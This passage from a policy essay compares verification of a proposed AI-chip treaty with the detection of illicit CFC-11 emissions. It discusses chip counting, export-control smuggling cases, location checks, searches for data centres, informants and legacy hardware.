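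Suppose that an outsider uses 100,000 certified chips from members and 20,000 uncertified ones of its own, all equally powerful. If members stop selling chips, its factories expand to make 60,000, or 30,000 if they cannot get more equipment. These numbers are invented:

| Members refuse to sell | Certified chips in use | Uncertified chips in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
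| Chips | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Equipment | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Both | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Refusing to sell chips halves the outsider's computing power but triples its number of chips without controls. Refusing to sell both chips and equipment leaves it with the least computing power, but with more chips without controls than if members refused to sell only equipment. The table does not account for the outsider's own production, which would probably grow over time if there were no ban.

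The case for refusing to sell equipment to outsiders is therefore stronger. Like the ban on CFCs, this refusal puts pressure on outsiders and reduces leakage, so members have a reason to keep enforcing it even if an outsider never joins. Members could keep selling certified chips to outsiders in the meantime. They would lose some of their leverage to make outsiders join, but the controls would spread to countries that had not accepted the treaty.

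This approach works only if an owner who wants to remove the controls cannot do so. If the outsider could easily disable them, continued chip sales would leave it with 120,000 uncontrolled chips, four times as many as if members had refused to sell both. Until certified chips can resist tampering by a government, members would have to inspect the chips they sold or stop selling them to outsiders.

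## Detecting uncertified or undeclared AI hardware

Scientists could discover the new CFC-11 because winds mix every tonne that escapes into one global concentration, which no government can alter or keep others from measuring. There is no comparable measurement for hidden AI chips. They use electricity and give off heat, but both are hard to distinguish from the electricity use and heat of ordinary buildings. Inspectors would have to count the chips using records of how many factories made, who bought them and where they are now. Much of that information would come from the companies and governments that a hardware mandate is meant to restrain.

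An inspector with a chip in hand can check its identity by having it sign a message with a secret key that its maker stored inside. This signature is harder to fake than a serial number on a label, but it is an imperfect test of whether the chip's controls still work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the record of such security features mixed at best, and note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Finding the chips that nobody has shown to an inspector is a bigger problem.

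### Counting chips

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist, though not precisely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates Nvidia's output largely from its revenue, because the company doesn't consistently report how many of each chip it sells. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock, which is equivalent to 20.2 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these H100-equivalents to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

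Whether a count can reveal a violation depends on how large the violation is compared with the error in the count. The rise in CFC-11 emissions was 13 ± 5 Gg a year, or 2.6 times its error. Suppose that factories make 10 million AI chips in a year and inspectors know this to within 5 per cent. The error is 500,000 chips, so 100,000 undeclared ones are only a fifth of it. The chip figures here are illustrative:

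| | Violation | Error | Violation ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 emissions | 13 Gg a year | 5 Gg a year | 2.6 |
| Chip output known to within 5 per cent | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 0.2 |
| Chip output known to within 1 per cent | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 |
| Chip output known to within 0.1 per cent | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 10 |

To do as well as the atmospheric scientists did, inspectors would need to know output to within about 0.4 per cent.

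In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners. This one mistake had inflated its estimate of the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5 per cent (Epoch AI, 2026).

Inspectors inside the factories could do much better, because they could count finished chips instead of estimating the number from revenue. They would have few places to watch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a figure of fewer than two dozen plants making advanced chips in 2023. TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins an AI processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

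Memory also provides a second count. Suppose that each AI chip needs eight stacks of memory, that memory makers ship 80.8 million stacks, and that chipmakers report 10 million finished chips. Then

80,800,000 − 8 × 10,000,000 = 800,000 stacks

are missing, enough for 100,000 undeclared chips. But if defects ruined 1 per cent of the stacks, that would explain the whole gap. Inspectors would have to count the scrap too, or a chipmaker could hide production behind it, much as a chemical company could hide CFC-11 production behind a claim that its carbon tetrachloride went into something legal.

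Uncertainty about the lifetime of CFC-11 largely cancelled out when scientists compared emissions in one period with those in another. Errors in counting chips would cancel less fully, because output is growing so fast. If output rose from 10 million to 25 million chips in a year, a 5 per cent error would grow from 500,000 chips to 1.25 million.

### Following chips to their owners

Even a perfect count of the chips made in factories would not show where they went. In an early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggested that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the AI model they are training, that developers should keep records to explain the snapshots, and that governments should monitor the supply chain so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips.

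Later work gives chip tracking even more weight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends it over relying on finding secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a violator may not need a large data centre.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine what the United States could put in place within about a year. Checking invoices and shipping records is the least intrusive option, but they rate its effectiveness as low. Companies can forge documents, and the trail becomes hard to follow once small resellers abroad trade the chips.

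They rate random returns much higher. An official would pick serial numbers from a register, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Suppose that an owner has secretly moved 5 per cent of its chips to another country. If officials ask for 60 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

If only 1 per cent are gone, officials need to ask for about 300 to have the same chance. The required sample is nearly the same size whether the owner has 10,000 chips or a million, so sampling avoids an error that grows with the total. The embassy would still need staff who could recognise a replica or a switched label.

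A trusted server can also help to establish a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply proves little, because networks add delays. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is tiny for this industry. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it can't detect diversion during shipping. A capable opponent might also distort the timing or extract the chip's secret key.

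All these methods can show that a registered chip is missing. None can find a chip that never entered the register.

### What chip smuggling has revealed

American export controls provide a real-world test of some of these methods. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. It is smaller than the bookkeeping mistake Epoch AI corrected the same month, so a world total alone would not have revealed the smuggling.

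Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. The first started from public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them because some may be wrong, and added an allowance for undetected smuggling, to reach about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely volume each one handled, to reach about 700,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so their estimates are not independent.

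The biggest unknown is how much smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of it, with a central guess of 25 per cent based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, so a single undiscovered case of that size would change the estimate considerably.

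One of the two came to light through a mismatch between records. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia's survey of the company's sites found equipment containing only about 86,000. The missing processors, roughly 50,000, may not all have gone to China, and no court has ruled on the matter.

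The other concerns three people with ties to the server maker Super Micro, whom American prosecutors charged in March 2026. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege in the indictment that they had a company in South-East Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that, to deal with inspections, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers with the right labels, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Switching on the machines would have exposed the dummies. Prosecutors also say that the buyer had no room to store or use so many servers, which a basic check of its business might have revealed. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) mentions that a Super Micro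 contractor has since been convicted, but this is unconfirmed.

According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, officers arrested three people later in March, after an FBI investigation, accusing them of ordering 750 servers worth about $170 million and falsely certifying that the servers were not for China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a company owner in California over a further $300 million worth of servers.

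Trade figures also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. As with smuggled CFCs, such a gap can have innocent causes. The comparison also worked partly because selling these chips is legal in China, so the smugglers' customers had little to hide there and Chinese customs had no obvious reason to leave the chips out. If China had joined a mandate and was secretly breaking it, its customs figures would be much less trustworthy.

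### Looking for data centres

Inspectors could also search for the data centres themselves, though Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this gets harder as data centres get smaller. The times in the last column follow from the estimate in MIRI's draft treaty that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's training limit.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
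|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | About a day |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 4 months |

Satellites work well only for finding the largest data centres. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than this single public test suggests. But Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden data centre, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

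Open research is still far from complete, even for data centres that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI looks for them in permits, company documents and satellite images. In November 2026, it estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 78 per cent.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much too.

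These methods also differ in whether they need the monitored country's permission. Electricity records require help from the local utility, and aircraft need access to the country's airspace, so a government that is cheating can refuse both. But it can't stop a satellite from passing overhead, just as China couldn't stop South Korean and Japanese stations from measuring CFC-11 from China. A chip treaty that relied only on measurements taken with the monitored country's consent would be weakest against the countries most likely to cheat.

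### Inspectors, insiders and spies

Inspections can fail even when a government lets inspectors in. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because its checks focused heavily on particular facilities. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear abilities. Inspectors of AI chips would likewise need to ask what a country could be running outside its declared data centres.

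Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites only as supplements, because a determined violator could get around them. To counter hidden data centres, they put more trust in tracking chips from the factory onward, in chips that block forbidden programs, and in possible disclosures by the staff that secret projects need. The paper describing GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, lists 287 contributors, and the one for Google's Gemini lists 1,254.

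Suppose that each person on a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that someone does is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

With 30 people, the chance is only 26 per cent. A government could lower the odds further by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI systems may take over more of the research, which would leave fewer people who could talk. Someone would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

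Spying doesn't require the consent of the country being watched. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work. But other countries may find such evidence hard to check, and the intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it was obtained. The CFC-11 measurements were much easier to trust because scientists published them and the results from two separate networks agreed.

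### Legacy chips

Legacy chips could hide new violations, much as old foam helped hide new CFC-11 production. An inspector who finds a chip without controls would have to determine whether it was made legally before the mandate or illegally after it.

Old chips would take a long time to wear out. An American supercomputing centre replaced only about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 Nvidia processors a year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, a stock of 20 million chips would lose 90,000 a year. Owners usually replace chips sooner because newer ones are faster, but the old ones still work and someone else can buy them.

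Legacy chips' share of the world's computing power would shrink quickly. If the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would provide 40 per cent of it after one year and 16 per cent after two. This helps if the aim is to keep violators well behind the leading developers. It helps much less in enforcing a fixed limit such as 10²⁴ operations, which 20,000 H100s, a thousandth of the present stock, could reach in about half a day.

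Governments could prevent much of the confusion by registering legacy chips before a mandate begins. After that, any unregistered chip would be a violation, whatever its age. The parties to the ozone treaty could not do this because they never had a list of the world's foam. Scher and colleagues would build the register partly from several years of sales records, and they expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable suppliers. Owners of smuggled chips would have a reason not to register them, though an amnesty might persuade some to do so.

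Replacing legacy chips would remove the problem, but Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Monitoring devices attached to the old chips could be cheaper, but engineers still have to develop and test them. If every new chip is registered, at least the hidden stock cannot grow. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden chips would then matter mainly when countries join.

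### From a suspicion to a culprit

The CFC-11 investigation needed different evidence at each stage, and a chip investigation would too:

| Question | Evidence for CFC-11 | Possible evidence for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone breaking the rules? | Global concentrations | More chips made than registered, or trade figures that disagree |
| Where? | Peaks at Gosan and Hateruma | Location checks, satellite images, informants |
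| Who is responsible? | Interviews, foam samples, court records | Contracts, company records, testimony |

With chips, investigators might not work through these questions in order. An informant could name a company and a building before any count showed a gap. That would be useful because the counts are imprecise. Inspectors would still need to visit the building, since informants can be wrong or have a grudge.

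Finding a secret data centre would not show whether the government knew about it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A government should normally notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one would be evidence against it. But treating that failure as proof of guilt might punish a government for poor policing. In the CFC-11 case, foam makers in ten Chinese provinces admitted using the gas, yet it remains unclear how much the national government knew.

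### How much time detection can take

CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013, and the public learned of it in May 2018, five and a quarter years later. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months as of October 2026. At that rate, it would double seven times during a delay of that length, a 128-fold increase. If the delay is counted as six years, from 2012, the last normal year of emissions, it would double eight times, a 256-fold increase. Growth may well slow, as it has since 2023, but the industry would still change greatly if inspectors took that long to report a violation.

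The Super Micro case moved faster. Prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 over orders allegedly placed in 2024 and 2025. But even in two years, quarterly sales of computing power can grow more than sixfold.

Late detection could also do more lasting harm with AI hardware than with CFC-11. The CFC-11 that escaped before 2019 should delay the ozone layer's recovery by roughly a year, and the damage grew more slowly once the factories closed. Closing a data centre doesn't remove a model already trained there, because the owner can keep copies elsewhere. The ozone treaty normally gives an accused country three months to reply to a complaint. In that time, even 150 hidden H100s could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft.

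Governments therefore could not rely on yearly reports and occasional inspections to stop a forbidden training run, although the risk of later discovery might deter some violators. They would have to keep chips away from unmonitored owners or use controls that block the run. Automatic location checks could raise an alarm within hours, but only for registered chips that are switched on and connected.
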